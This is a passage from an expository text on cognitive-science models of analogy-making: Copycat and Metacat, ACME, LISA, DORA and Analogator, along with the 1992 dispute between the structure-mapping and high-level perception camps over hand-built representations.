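In his early memo *The Copycat Project*, which shares its title with the later chapter, Hofstadter (1984) compares the alphabet to the ideal gas of physics, a model that no real gas fits exactly but that isolates the properties that matter. He had spent years looking for ever smaller domains that still showed the main features of analogy.

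The letters in this world have few properties. They come in a fixed order, where every letter except a has a predecessor and every letter except z has a successor. Hofstadter and Mitchell left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words they might spell, and arithmetical facts such as t being eleven places after i. They kept small whole numbers, so the program can register that a group contains three letters. They also gave the program no bias towards reading from left to right or towards forward alphabetical order, although people have both.

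"Successor" is meant to represent any relation between two different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", so a run of letters like abc can represent a family or a workplace. Sameness is the other basic relation, and Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that these two are enough to build structures of any complexity. That makes the domain rich, but it doesn't show that a program that handles letters could also handle families.

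### Slippage

The obvious rule for the change from abc to abd is "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". It works for ijk, but Mitchell and Hofstadter's *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* gives two other targets for which it fails.

| Target | Answer if the rule stays as it is | Concepts that change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl | none | ijl |
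| iijjkk | iijjkl | letter → group of letters | iijjll |
| xyz | none, since z has no successor | first → last, right → left, successor → predecessor | wyz |

For iijjkk, the literal answer breaks up the final pair of k's. Most people see three pairs instead of six letters, so the pair kk corresponds to the single letter c, and "letter" in the rule has to become "group of letters". Hofstadter calls this substitution a slippage, in which one concept replaces a related one because both have the same role in different situations.

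For xyz, many people suggest xya, but Hofstadter ruled this out by making the alphabet stop at z, so the solver has to look at the strings again. Because abc starts with the first letter of the alphabet and xyz ends with the last, a can correspond to z. Then c corresponds to x, and reading xyz backwards turns successors into predecessors. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz.

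A slippage needs a reason, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call a pressure. Nothing in ijk suggests reading it backwards, so hjk would be a bizarre answer to the first problem. But suppose aabc changes to aabd and the target is ijkk. The doubled letters are at opposite ends of the two strings, which is a reason to match aa with kk and c with i. Most people who take both doubled letters into account answer hjkk, while those who ignore the doubled a answer ijll.

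Hofstadter claimed in a 1984 memo that no fixed rule, however elaborate, could cover every case. One such rule would be to always prefer the most abstract description of the change. If abc changes to abd, this rule changes cde to cdf. But cde also has a c in a prominent place, and changing it to d gives the tempting answer dde. The memo gives many such examples and leaves the theoretical argument to another work. The examples make the claim plausible but don't prove it, and they explain why Copycat lets several pressures compete within each problem.

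### The Slipnet

Copycat stores its concepts in a network called the Slipnet, which has about 60 nodes, including the 26 letters, the numbers from one to five, and concepts such as "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the shorter the link, the more easily one concept can slip to the other.

Each node has a level of activation, which represents how relevant its concept seems at that moment. When the program finds an example of the concept in the strings, the node's activation rises. The node passes some of this activation to its neighbours, with more going to the closer ones, and gradually loses the rest. A node whose activation exceeds a threshold has some chance of jumping to full activation.

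Many links have a label that is itself a concept in the network. "Opposite", for example, labels the links between left and right, between first and last, and between successor and predecessor. When the "opposite" node becomes active, all these links shorten. One slippage between opposites therefore makes others more likely, which is how the changes in the xyz problem can occur together.

Each concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, a number for how far it is from anything directly visible in the strings. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so they keep influencing the run once the program has found them. They also resist slipping, because Hofstadter and Mitchell think good analogies preserve what is deep and let surface details change.

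Conceptual depth in Copycat often agrees with Gentner's theory, which treats relations as more abstract than attributes and higher-order relations as more abstract still. But Gentner ranks statements by their form. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave the attribute "first letter of the alphabet" a greater depth than the relation "successor" because they considered the attribute harder to see.

### Workspace and codelets

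The program analyses the strings in a separate area called the workspace. At the start, it has only the type of each letter, which letters are next to each other, and which are leftmost and rightmost. It then builds five kinds of structure:

- A description attaches a concept to a letter or a group, such as "first in the alphabet" to the a in abc.
- A bond links two neighbours in the same string by sameness, successorship or predecessorship.
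- A group joins neighbours that have the same kind of bond, such as kk or abc.
- A correspondence pairs an object in the base with one in the target and lists the concepts behind the pairing. Some of these are identities (both objects are rightmost), and others are slippages (one is leftmost, the other rightmost).
- A rule describes the change from abc to abd by filling in the template "Replace … by …".

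When the mapping is ready, the program uses its slippages to translate the rule, then applies the translated rule to the target. The mapping can leave some letters out, as in one run with the target pqrs where the b in abc never corresponded to anything.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all this work. There are 24 types, according to *Metacat* (Marshall, 1999), a dissertation on Copycat's successor. To bond two r's, one codelet proposes the bond, another estimates how well it fits with what is already there, and a third builds it. The process can stop at any stage, so Copycat spends little computation on weak ideas.

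New codelets come from three sources. The program constantly adds general ones that look for any kind of structure, codelets that have run can add others to follow up on their results, and active Slipnet nodes add codelets that look for more examples of their own concept. Discoveries in the workspace activate concepts, which then direct the search for further discoveries.

Marshall illustrates this loop with the target mrrjjj. Codelets first build the groups rr and jjj, which activates "sameness group". That makes the single m more likely to become a group too, of length one. Three groups of different lengths activate "length", and the program can then represent the string as 1–2–3, a successor group like abc but made of numbers. Increasing the last number by one gives mrrjjjj. Copycat produces this answer only occasionally, and usually produces mrrkkk.

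Codelets wait in a pool called the coderack, each with a number called its urgency, and the program picks one at random to run next. The higher a codelet's urgency, the better its chances:

P(codelet i runs next) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Hofstadter gave this formula for Jumbo, an earlier program that rearranged jumbled letters into word-like strings, and planned to use the same kind of selection in Copycat. If the pool contains 90 codelets of urgency 1 and one of urgency 10, the total urgency is 100, so the urgent codelet has a 10% chance of running next and the others together have a 90% chance. A program that always ran the most urgent codelet would pursue one idea at a time and might never try the rest. Random selection lets the program develop many ideas side by side, with faster progress on the promising ones. Hofstadter calls this a parallel terraced scan, because each idea has to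 pass a quick test before the program explores it further.

Jumbo was one of several programs from Hofstadter's group. Others included Seek-Whence, which looked for patterns in number sequences, Tabletop, which found counterparts among objects on a table, and Letter Spirit, which was meant to design alphabets in a consistent style.

Chance also affects which objects the codelets examine. They are more likely to examine objects that have many descriptions based on active concepts, or few connections to the rest of the workspace. When a proposed structure is incompatible with an existing one, the two compete, and the stronger usually wins.

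*Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) shows such competitions between correspondences in a run on the target ssrrqqpp. A correspondence between a and the first letter s had only one pair of concepts supporting it. It was replaced by a rival correspondence between a and the whole group ss, which had four.

The program then had to choose between two mappings. It could keep the left-to-right direction and let successor slip to predecessor, which leads to ssrrqqoo. Or it could match the strings crosswise and keep successor as it was, which leads to ttrrqqpp. The two were equally strong, and the program chose the first by chance. SME gives the same result whenever it compares the same two descriptions under the same settings, but Copycat can give different answers to the same problem.

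### Temperature

How random Copycat's choices should be depends on how much it has already worked out. It measures this with a temperature from 0 to 100. The temperature starts at 100, when the workspace has no structure. It falls as codelets build strong structures that are consistent with one another, and rises when they destroy structures.

The temperature in turn controls the amount of randomness. Suppose that a codelet has to choose between two objects, and one is twice as salient as the other, meaning that it should attract twice as much attention. At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose it, which is a chance of two in three. At a very high temperature, the choice is close to even. At a very low one, the more salient object wins much more often than two times in three. A high temperature also makes it easier for a weak newcomer to displace a strong structure.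 (Hofstadter and Mitchell describe these relationships in words, and refer readers to Mitchell's 1993 book on Copycat for the algebraic formulas and parameter values.)

Mitchell and Hofstadter justify the design with a problem from probability theory. A gambler has a slot machine with two arms and doesn't know how often either pays. John Holland showed in 1975 that the best strategy is to keep trying both, but to favour the arm that looks better by a margin that grows exponentially as evidence comes in. In Copycat, each way of structuring the strings is like an arm, and the falling temperature increasingly favours the better ones. The comparison supports the general strategy, but it doesn't show that Copycat's settings are the best.

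Simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions among a very large number of possibilities, also uses a temperature to control randomness. The programmer sets the temperature schedule in advance, usually as a steady decrease. Copycat's temperature instead depends on the current state of the workspace and can rise and fall many times in a run. If an approach fails, the temperature goes up and the program starts exploring again.

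Hofstadter and Mitchell later realised that the final temperature could also serve as a rating of the answer, since a low temperature means that a lot of consistent structure supports the answer. fargonauts' *Copycat*, a Python version of the program, comes with a sample of ten runs in which abc changes to abd and the target is ppqqrr. Six runs produced ppqqss, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and four produced ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3, so the less literal answer was more frequent and also had the better rating. The two measures need not agree, though, because frequency depends on how easily the program reaches an answer, while temperature depends on how well the structures fit.

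### The run on xyz

Mitchell and Hofstadter followed one run on xyz from start to finish:

1. At temperature 100, codelets begin to match the letters of abc with those of abd and to propose bonds within each string.
2. A correspondence forms between c and z, because both are rightmost. The change from c to d has activated "successor". The temperature drops to 76.
3. A proposed predecessor bond between z and y comes to nothing, and a successor bond replaces it, since "successor" is now active. The temperature is 71.
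4. Codelets group abc as a successor group running to the right and build the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". They then group xyz in the same way and match a with x, b with y, and c with z. The temperature is close to 0.
5. Every pair of concepts in the mapping is an identity, so the rule stays the same. The program tries to replace z by its successor and fails.
6. The temperature jumps back to 100. The correspondence between a and x breaks, and the program activates the node for z, the letter that caused the failure. Activation spreads from there to "last in the alphabet" and on to "first in the alphabet".
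7. After some unsuccessful attempts, a correspondence forms between a and z, based on two slippages, leftmost → rightmost and first → last. Codelets start to rebuild xyz as a predecessor group running to the left. The temperature falls to 60.
8. The new mapping is complete, with a matched to z, b to y, and c to x. Its slippages turn the rule into "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

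The seventh step depends on two effects of the failure. Before the failure, the program hadn't treated "first" and "last" as relevant, and they were too far apart in the Slipnet to support a correspondence. Activation from z made them relevant, and the high temperature let a weak new idea compete with the existing structures.

The answer also depends on the slippages occurring together. Copycat sometimes answers yyz, using the rule "replace the leftmost letter by its successor". In this case, rightmost has slipped to leftmost, but successor hasn't slipped to predecessor.

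This run was unusual because Copycat rarely found wyz at the time, and more often answered xyd, yyz or xyz. In most runs, the correspondence between a and z either never formed or soon broke. The run shows that the program could reorganise its description of a problem in this way, but not that it did so reliably.

### Descriptions in place of predicates

During a run, Copycat's codelets build descriptions, bonds and groups, which are the equivalent of SME's predicates. Before the failure on xyz, the workspace contained the equivalent of SUCCESSOR(z, y), meaning that z comes after y. By the end it contained PREDECESSOR(y, z), meaning that y comes before z. The two express the same fact in different forms, much like RED(block) and COLOR(block) = RED. Copycat chooses between the forms itself and can switch when a mapping fails.

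This re-representation goes much further than in Evans's ANALOGY, and it also relaxes SME's rule that relations must have identical names. Minimal ascension could match SUCCESSOR with PREDECESSOR if they shared a close category, but its hierarchy of categories stays fixed during the comparison. In Copycat, the distance between the two concepts changes during the run, so they can match in one problem and not in another.

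However, the program can't add to the set of about 60 concepts that Hofstadter and Mitchell gave it to choose from. People can see that the string ace goes up by two letters at a time, but in 1988 Hofstadter and Mitchell listed it among the targets that would require additions to the program. The two research groups came to disagree about, among other things, how much credit Copycat deserves for building its own descriptions.

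### What the designers put in by hand

The conceptual depths are the clearest case of human judgement built into the program. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave high values to concepts that they had seen come up repeatedly and that seemed to be behind the best insights into many problems. The values therefore reflect their view of what makes a good answer. This creates a risk of tailorability similar to that of hand-written descriptions, because a designer could adjust the depths until familiar problems came out well. But the program uses the same starting values for every problem, which at least prevents a designer from adjusting them for each one.

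Copycat doesn't learn. The Slipnet returns to its initial state before each run, and the program keeps no record of earlier problems or answers. It doesn't retrieve a base from memory either, since every problem supplies one. Marshall compares these omissions to the way physicists ignore friction when they first study motion. The comparison is reasonable for a study of slippage, but the omissions mean that Copycat covers only part of analogy-making.

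Copycat's template for rules also covers only changes to a single letter, so the program can't handle a problem in which abc changes to cba or abcc.

Some of Copycat's answers are strange because the program occasionally builds groups for no good reason, such as rss at the end of ppqqrrss, or makes slippages that nothing in the problem suggests. Marshall considers this acceptable, because a program that excluded every unlikely view would also miss the creative ones. He does criticise Copycat for being unable to tell the difference. It gives a good answer a lower temperature than a bad one, but a single number isn't enough to explain why one analogy is better than another.

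### Metacat

Marshall built Metacat to correct this. It keeps Copycat's workspace, Slipnet and codelets, and adds three components:

- Themes are short statements of the ideas behind a mapping. "String position: opposite", for example, means that the leftmost object in one string corresponds to the rightmost object in the other. An active theme encourages structures that agree with it, and a theme with negative activation discourages them.
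- The temporal trace records the important events of a run, such as a new rule, a slippage or a failure. Codelets can search this record for patterns, as they search the strings.
- The episodic memory stores a description of each answer for use in later problems.

The xyz problem shows why the trace is useful. After failing to find a successor for z, Copycat usually broke some structures and then rebuilt the same ones. It ran into the same obstacle nine times per run on average, and sometimes 20 or 30 times. The temperature rose with each failure, but the program had no way to detect that it was repeating itself.

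In one of Marshall's runs, Metacat failed three times with the same rule and the same theme, "string position: identity". At step 1197 (each step runs one codelet), a codelet found this pattern in the trace, the program's record of its own behaviour, and gave the theme strong negative activation. Correspondences soon formed between a and z and between c and x. The negative activation ended before the mapping was complete, so another codelet reapplied it at step 2001, and the program reached the answer wyz at step 2170. In this run, Metacat left a loop because of the trace, but one run isn't enough to measure how much it improved on Copycat's average of nine failures.

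Metacat can also compare answers. Suppose rst changes to rsu, and the target is again xyz. The answer wyz is possible here too, but it is less justified because rst isn't at either end of the alphabet. The stored descriptions of the two wyz answers differ in one theme, "alphabetic position: opposite", which is present only in the abc problem. The program can use such differences to write a short comparison in English. It can also recall an earlier answer whose themes resemble those of a new one.

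The program's English commentary can make it seem to understand more than it does. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* describes a setting that makes the commentary more neutral for people worried about the Eliza effect, the tendency to read human understanding into a computer's words.

Metacat can also work backwards from an answer. If a user supplies the answer wyz, the program builds one rule for the change from abc to abd and another for the change from xyz to wyz. It then compares the two rules to find which slippages would connect them. This doesn't always work. In one run with the answer dyz, which combines the reversal of xyz with a literal change to d, the program never found the rule it needed and stopped after three attempts.

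Metacat accepts more kinds of change than Copycat, including changes to several letters at once, but a preference for abstract rules can still keep it from finding an answer. In one run, eqe changed to qeq, and the target was abbbc. The program built one rule that swapped the letters of the string and another that listed a new letter for each position. Swapping makes no sense for abbbc, which has three different letters, but the program strongly preferred that rule because it was more abstract and concise. It first failed at step 1104, and a codelet detected the repetition only at step 4280. After three attempts to discourage the themes involved, the program stopped at step 5933 without an answer, although the second rule would have given qeeeq.

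## ACME, LISA and DORA: analogy in networks of simple units

Copycat spreads activation through its concepts, but its codelets still build the mapping piece by piece. In 1989 Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard published ACME (Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine), which uses a connectionist network to choose the mapping. *Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) explains the appeal of combining symbolic structure with such networks. Symbolic programs handle structure well but are often rigid, while connectionist networks cope well with partial matches but have great difficulty representing who did what to whom.

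### One unit for each possible correspondence

Like SME, ACME starts with two lists of statements in predicate notation. It creates a unit for every correspondence the notation permits. Two predicates can pair if they have the same number of arguments, whatever their names, so LIQUID can pair with FLAT-TOP. The networks grow quickly. When Burns and Holyoak, in *Competing Models of Analogy*, ran ACME on one of Copycat's letter-string problems, it built 421 units and 4,463 links.

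An excitatory link joins two correspondences that support each other. In the water and heat example, FLOW–FLOW supports water–heat, because water and heat have the same position in the two FLOW statements. An inhibitory link joins rivals, such as water–heat and water–coffee. The units then update their activations together, over and over, until the values stop changing. ACME uses a rule from the neural network researcher Stephen Grossberg:

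new activation = a(1 − d) + E(1 − a) + I(a + 0.3)

Here a is the unit's current activation and d is the fraction of it that decays at each step. E is the total excitation arriving at the unit, and I is the total inhibition, a negative number. Each link carries its weight multiplied by the sender's activation, and units with activation at or below zero send nothing. The rule keeps every activation between −0.3 and 1.

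This example uses a network of three units, with round numbers in place of the program's own settings. The excitatory weight is 0.2, the inhibitory weight is −0.2 and the decay is 0.1. FLOW–FLOW also receives a constant input of 0.2 because the two names are identical. All three units start at 0.1.

| Step | FLOW–FLOW | water–heat | water–coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
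| 1 | 0.288 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0.659 | 0.359 | −0.008 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.508 | −0.082 |
| Settled | 0.762 | 0.604 | −0.164 |

In step 1, decay reduces water–heat to 0.09. It then gains 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 from FLOW–FLOW and loses 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 to its rival, which brings it back to 0.1. Water–coffee has the same decay and loss but gains nothing, so it drops to 0.082. Without the link from FLOW–FLOW, the two rivals would always stay equal.

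The full network is less one-sided because LIQUID–LIQUID and FLAT-TOP–FLAT-TOP both support water–coffee. But FLOW–FLOW and four pairs of entities excite each other, and one of these pairs, beaker–coffee, also inhibits water–coffee. Connected groups of correspondences therefore tend to end up more active than their rivals. SME forbids two rival correspondences from appearing in the same mapping, whereas inhibition in ACME only makes this unlikely.

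### Structure, similarity and purpose

Holyoak and Thagard's theory has three kinds of constraint. The structural constraint corresponds to SME's structural consistency, and ACME implements it through the links between units. The semantic constraint favours pairs with similar meanings by giving them extra excitation. This discourages the absurd pairs that SME produced in large numbers when Falkenhainer and colleagues removed its rule about identical names.

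The pragmatic constraint favours whatever matters to the reasoner's goals. ACME gives extra excitation to a correspondence that the user presumes to be correct, and inhibits parts of the descriptions that matter less. Barbara Spellman and Holyoak tested the effect of goals on people with a story about two planets:

- On one planet, Afflu is richer than Barebrute, and Barebrute is militarily stronger than Compak.
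- On the other, Grainwell is richer than Hungerall, and Millpower is stronger than Mightless.

Barebrute could correspond to Hungerall, because each was the poorer country, or to Millpower, because each was the stronger one. Readers preferred Hungerall by 43% to 35% when their task concerned economics, and Millpower by 65% to 29% when it concerned military strength. Spellman and Holyoak reproduced this shift in ACME by inhibiting the less relevant statements, but SME's designers wanted goals to act mainly before and after the mapping.

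An extension of ACME draws inferences by substitution, much as SME does. The modeller still writes both descriptions and decides which predicates are similar and which correspondences to presume.

Hummel and Holyoak also came to think that ACME was too good at mapping. Consider three boys and three dogs:

| Property | Boys who have it | Property | Dogs that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| smart | Bill, Steve | hungry | Rover, Fido |
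| tall | Bill, Tom | friendly | Rover, Blackie |
| timid | Tom | frisky | Blackie |

The only consistent solution pairs Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie. ACME finds it as easily as it solves a meaningful analogy. But people tend to work through it like a puzzle, perhaps noticing that Steve and Fido each have one property and then testing the remaining options. Hummel and Holyoak made a related criticism about memory, that ACME and SME both process large numbers of possible pairs and neither algorithm explains why a network of 10,000 nodes should be harder for a person than one of ten.

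### The binding problem

In ACME, ordinary program code reads the statements and sets up the units and links before the network starts, so the network doesn't represent the statements themselves. A network that has to hold a statement in its own activity faces the binding problem of how to record which thing fills which role. Suppose one group of units represents John, another Mary and a third loving. If all three are active together, the pattern is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

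One solution is to have a separate unit for each combination of person and role. "John loves Mary" then activates John-as-lover and Mary-as-beloved, and "Mary loves John" activates Mary-as-lover and John-as-beloved. This distinguishes the statements, but they now share no units, even though they involve the same people and the same emotion. Hummel and Holyoak argue that more elaborate codes, such as Paul Smolensky's tensor products, have the same problem. The better such a code records who fills which role, the less similarity it preserves between statements about the same things.

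### Binding by timing in LISA

Hummel and Holyoak's model LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies) binds roles to their fillers by timing. Its semantic units represent simple features. John activates "human", "adult" and "male", and the role of lover activates features such as "actor", "emotion" and "positive". In "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in synchrony with those for the lover, and the units for Mary with those for the beloved. The two groups fire alternately. In "Mary loves John", the same units fire in different pairings, so the two statements are distinct but similar.

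This timing exists only while a statement is active. For long-term storage, LISA uses additional units to record each pairing of a role and its filler, and others to join the pairings into a statement. Activating a stored statement recreates the timing.

To map two descriptions, LISA makes one of them the driver and the other the recipient:

1. The program activates a statement in the driver, and its role-filler pairs take turns to fire.
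2. The features they activate also excite units in the recipient, which compete to respond.
3. Connections grow stronger between units in the two descriptions that are active at the same time, and weaker when only one of them is active.
4. The program moves on to another statement, and the connections it has already learned influence the next competition.

Suppose the driver contains "John loves Mary" and the recipient contains "Bill likes Susan" and "Peter fears Beth". John shares the same features with Bill as with Peter, since all three are adult men. But loving shares the features "emotion" and "positive" with liking, and only "emotion" with fearing. The liking statement therefore becomes more active and passes some of that activation back to Bill, so John maps to Bill.

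The next statement in the driver might be "Mary gave John flowers", which could map to either "Susan gave Bill candy" or "Beth gave Peter a watch". Even if flowers are no more like candy than like a watch, the connections from Mary to Susan and from John to Bill now favour the candy. LISA thus achieves structural consistency without listing all possible correspondences in advance.

To encourage one-to-one mapping, LISA weakens competing connections by the same total amount that one connection grows. If a unit has five incoming connections and one grows by 0.2, each of the other four loses 0.05. The same rule applies to a unit's outgoing connections.

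LISA represents meaning with features, so an argument's position in a list doesn't matter. It can match TALL(Abe) and SHORT(Bill) to TALLER-THAN(Chris, Dean), pairing Abe with Chris and Bill with Dean. SME and ACME can't, because the predicates have different numbers of arguments. Mitchell's two uses of "bridge" present the same obstacle, and LISA could match them only if it had suitable features for both.

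### The limit on how much fits

Only a few groups can take turns before the first has to fire again. The number depends on the time between a group's bursts of activity divided by the length of each burst. Hummel and Holyoak estimated from recordings of cells in the visual systems of cats and monkeys that four to six groups can stay separate. "John loves Mary" needs two groups and "Mary gave John flowers" needs three, so a system with room for five can hold both statements at once. A system with room for three has to process them one after the other, and one with room for two can't reliably represent the second statement.

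Nested statements are also difficult. In "Sam knows that John loves Mary", the whole of "John loves Mary" has to fire in synchrony with the role of the thing known, but John and Mary have to fire at different times, or their roles get confused. LISA handles the two levels separately, first "Sam knows X" and then the contents of X.

The boys-and-dogs problem shows how the limit affects mapping. LISA failed when it processed one statement at a time, and also when all five statements about the boys were active together. It succeeded reliably only with both descriptions active at once, which takes ten groups. It also solved easier versions within its limit, for example when Hummel and Holyoak changed "Fido is hungry" to "Fido is clever", which resembles "Steve is smart". These results fit the difficulty people have with the problem, but they depend on the estimate of four to six groups. Hummel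 and Holyoak acknowledge that binding by synchrony is controversial as a theory of the brain. They are more committed to the view that any realistic way of binding roles dynamically will have a limit.

LISA also retrieves a base from memory by the same process, except that it can't learn new connections during retrieval. Hummel and Holyoak tested this with a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In an experiment by Mark Keane, 88% of participants recalled an earlier story about a surgeon and a brain tumour, but only 12% recalled one about a general capturing a fortress. LISA's retrieval score was 0.43 for the surgeon, 0.34 for an abstract version of the problem and 0.23 for the general. These scores aren't percentages of people, so only their order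 can be compared with Keane's result. Once it had a base, LISA mapped all seven objects correctly for the surgeon and six of the seven for the general.

The modeller supplies LISA's statements, its features and the order in which statements become active, which can decide the answer. In the planets example, Hummel and Holyoak activated the economic statement three times and the military one once. The connection from Barebrute to Hungerall reached 0.63, and the one to Millpower reached 0.05. When they reversed the emphasis, the values were 0.08 for Hungerall and 0.65 for Millpower. The simulation shows how a goal could determine the mapping by directing attention, but Hummel and Holyoak had to direct LISA's attention themselves.

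### Learning relations from examples

All these programs begin with a vocabulary of relations. In *A Symbolic-Connectionist Model of Relation Discovery*, Doumas and Hummel (2005) objected that modellers had to write this vocabulary by hand, which left unexplained how anyone learns a relation such as "bigger than". In *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts*, Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer (2008) addressed this question with DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), which builds on LISA.

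Doumas and Martin (2018), in *Learning structured representations from experience*, attribute DORA's learning to comparison, sensitivity to time and a form of Hebbian learning, in which links grow stronger between units that are active together. For "bigger than", the process works roughly like this:

1. Each object starts as an unstructured set of features. An elephant might be "animal", "grey" and "large", with nothing to mark size as a separate property.
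2. DORA compares the elephant with a bear. The features they share receive input from both and become the most active. A new unit learns to respond to these features, and so becomes a first version of the predicate LARGE.
3. The new predicate also includes "animal", which the elephant and the bear share. Comparing the elephant with a large truck weakens this accidental feature.
4. DORA binds the predicate to an object by firing the two in direct succession. (LISA fires them together.)
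5. When larger and smaller things repeatedly occur together, DORA compares the pairs and links the two roles into one relation, BIGGER(x, y).

In this account, analogy helps create the relations that later analogies use. The model therefore predicts that comparing and mapping examples will help people learn an unfamiliar relation. Doumas and Hummel tested this prediction experimentally in *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication* and found that both helped.

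Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization*, extended the model to learn both the content of relations and their predicate form from input that contains no relations. They trained it on simple visual displays and found that its progress resembled the way children learn about relations. They also added reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards, to teach it the video game Breakout. The player in Breakout moves a paddle left and right to hit a ball. The model then transferred what it had learned to Pong, where the paddle moves up and down, the first time it played.

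The transfer depends on an analogy between moving right when the ball is to the right of the paddle and moving up when the ball is above it. A player who had learned only which movements go with which screen positions could transfer little. Still, both games consist of keeping a paddle in line with a ball, so they are an easy pair for a system that represents relative position.

DORA has to start with objects already separated from their background, and with features that describe those objects. Its procedures for comparing and mapping are also built in.

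### Learning to make the analogy

Analogator, an earlier connectionist network, learned the mapping itself from examples. In *Learning to See Analogies*, Blank (1997) objected to assuming analogical mechanisms in advance, and trained the network on problems with their solutions. In each problem, one item in the base is selected, and the network must find its counterpart in the target. Blank called the selected item the figure and everything else the ground.

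The network first learns to divide the base into figure and ground. Its internal activity from this step then becomes part of the input for the target, which it has to divide in a corresponding way. Blank used three kinds of problem: finding the matching shape in two arrangements of shapes, the matching part in two differently drawn letters, and the matching person in two family trees.

In the first experiments with letters, each part had a fixed place on the grid. When Blank let their positions vary, one network confused the stroke at the top of an "a" with a similar piece of the letter's body. Blank saw the error as a sign that the network had learned something about the shape of the parts regardless of position.

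Analogator needs neither predicates nor a matching algorithm, but Blank had to supply the correct figure and ground for every training scene. Its output is also narrower than SME's or ACME's, because it picks out the counterpart of one item and doesn't produce candidate inferences.

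## The dispute over who builds the representation

SME, ACME and LISA all start from statements that a person or another program has already written. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, argued that this leaves out the most important part of making an analogy. They called that part high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at a conceptual level. Someone who understands one political scandal in terms of an earlier one has to do this before there is anything to map.

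### The argument of 1992

The argument has four steps:

1. The hard part of an analogy is finding the relevant structure in a situation.
2. Which structure is relevant depends on the analogy, so no single description of a situation suits every comparison.
3. SME receives descriptions in which someone has already picked out the relevant structure, so that person has done the hard part.
4. A separate "representation module" could not take over that person's work, because perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

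Chalmers and his co-authors illustrated the first step with BACON, a program that its creators said had rediscovered Kepler's third law. Morrison and Dietrich (1995) explain the objection in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*. BACON received exactly the data it needed to derive the law, which made the task easy enough for a beginning physics student, whereas Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. Chalmers and colleagues called this selection of data 20-20 hindsight, and wrote that the descriptions in every published SME example were also designed in just the right way for the analogy.

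Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in defence of SME in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They agreed that the result of a comparison depends on the descriptions, and that researchers need to understand how people build them. They rejected the conclusion that mapping is not a separate process, and they thought Copycat was open to the same charge of hand-tailoring.

### Describing and mapping in turns

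An experiment by Douglas Medin and colleagues supports the second step of the argument. They showed people a drawing of a figure whose hand had three or four prongs, depending on whether a small bump counted as one. People who compared it with a three-pronged figure said both had three prongs, while those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said both had four.

Forbus and colleagues cite this experiment themselves and suggest how separate visual and mapping processes could produce the result. In their proposal, visual processing first produces a limited description that mentions only bumps. Mapping this description onto the three-pronged figure gives the candidate inference that the hand has three prongs, and further visual processing of the drawing then groups the three bumps of similar size. With the four-pronged figure, the inference is that there are four prongs, and the difference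 in size is ignored. This was a conjecture about people, although Ronald Ferguson had simulated similar processing with MAGI, a program that uses SME to find symmetry by comparing a description with itself.

PHINEAS, which Falkenhainer wrote in the late 1980s, is a working program that alternates between describing and mapping. It learns physical theories by analogy:

1. PHINEAS receives a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water.
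2. It tries to explain the changes with the physical theories it has, and fails because none of them covers heat.
3. It finds a stored case in which a flow of liquid made two pressures equal. SME compares the two behaviours and pairs pressure with temperature.
4. PHINEAS carries over the explanation as a new process, PROCESS-1, which amounts to heat flow.
5. The new process needs a path for the heat, and the description of the brick doesn't mention one. PHINEAS has the background knowledge that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid, so it uses the contact as the path.
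6. It simulates the new theory and checks whether the theory explains the original temperatures.

In the fifth step, the program adds to its description of the brick because the analogy requires it, but SME remains a separate module throughout. Forbus and colleagues compare this to breathing and blood circulation, which depend on each other, though researchers have learned a great deal by studying them as two systems. They add that Mitchell's own 1993 book on Copycat separates the parts of the program that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

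This convincingly answers the claim that describing and mapping are inseparable in principle. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the two processes have to exchange results while the analogy is under way, which Forbus and colleagues accept. PHINEAS allows this exchange, but a single run of SME on two finished lists doesn't.

### Tailorability and machine-made inputs

The third step of the argument concerns tailorability, the risk that a modeller's choice of hand-written descriptions produces the desired result. Chalmers and colleagues wrote that anyone who prepares a description for SME makes many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that the program is highly sensitive to each of them. In the water and heat example, writing CONDUCT instead of FLOW would have removed the central match. A modeller who tries several versions and publishes the one that works has shown only that some description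 gives the right answer.

Forbus and colleagues reply that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program still has to select. The beaker's diameter and the flat top of the coffee are examples. But the inputs contain few such distractions. The water description has three irrelevant statements and doesn't mention the table, the colour of the glass or the time of day.

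A better remedy is to let other programs or other people write the descriptions for purposes of their own. Forbus and colleagues give several cases:

- PHINEAS uses the Qualitative Process Engine (QPE), a program for reasoning about physical systems that researchers had also used in other projects.
- MARS solves thermodynamics problems by importing equations from a worked example. The worked examples come from CyclePad, a program that teaches engineering students.
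- Paul Thagard, one of ACME's two designers, supplied the fables and plays on which Forbus's group tested its retrieval program.

When Hofstadter reprinted the 1992 paper in 1995, he added a note that Forbus had since worked on modules that build representations. Forbus and colleagues objected to the word "since" because the 1989 SME article, which the critics had cited, already discussed PHINEAS and its machine-generated inputs.

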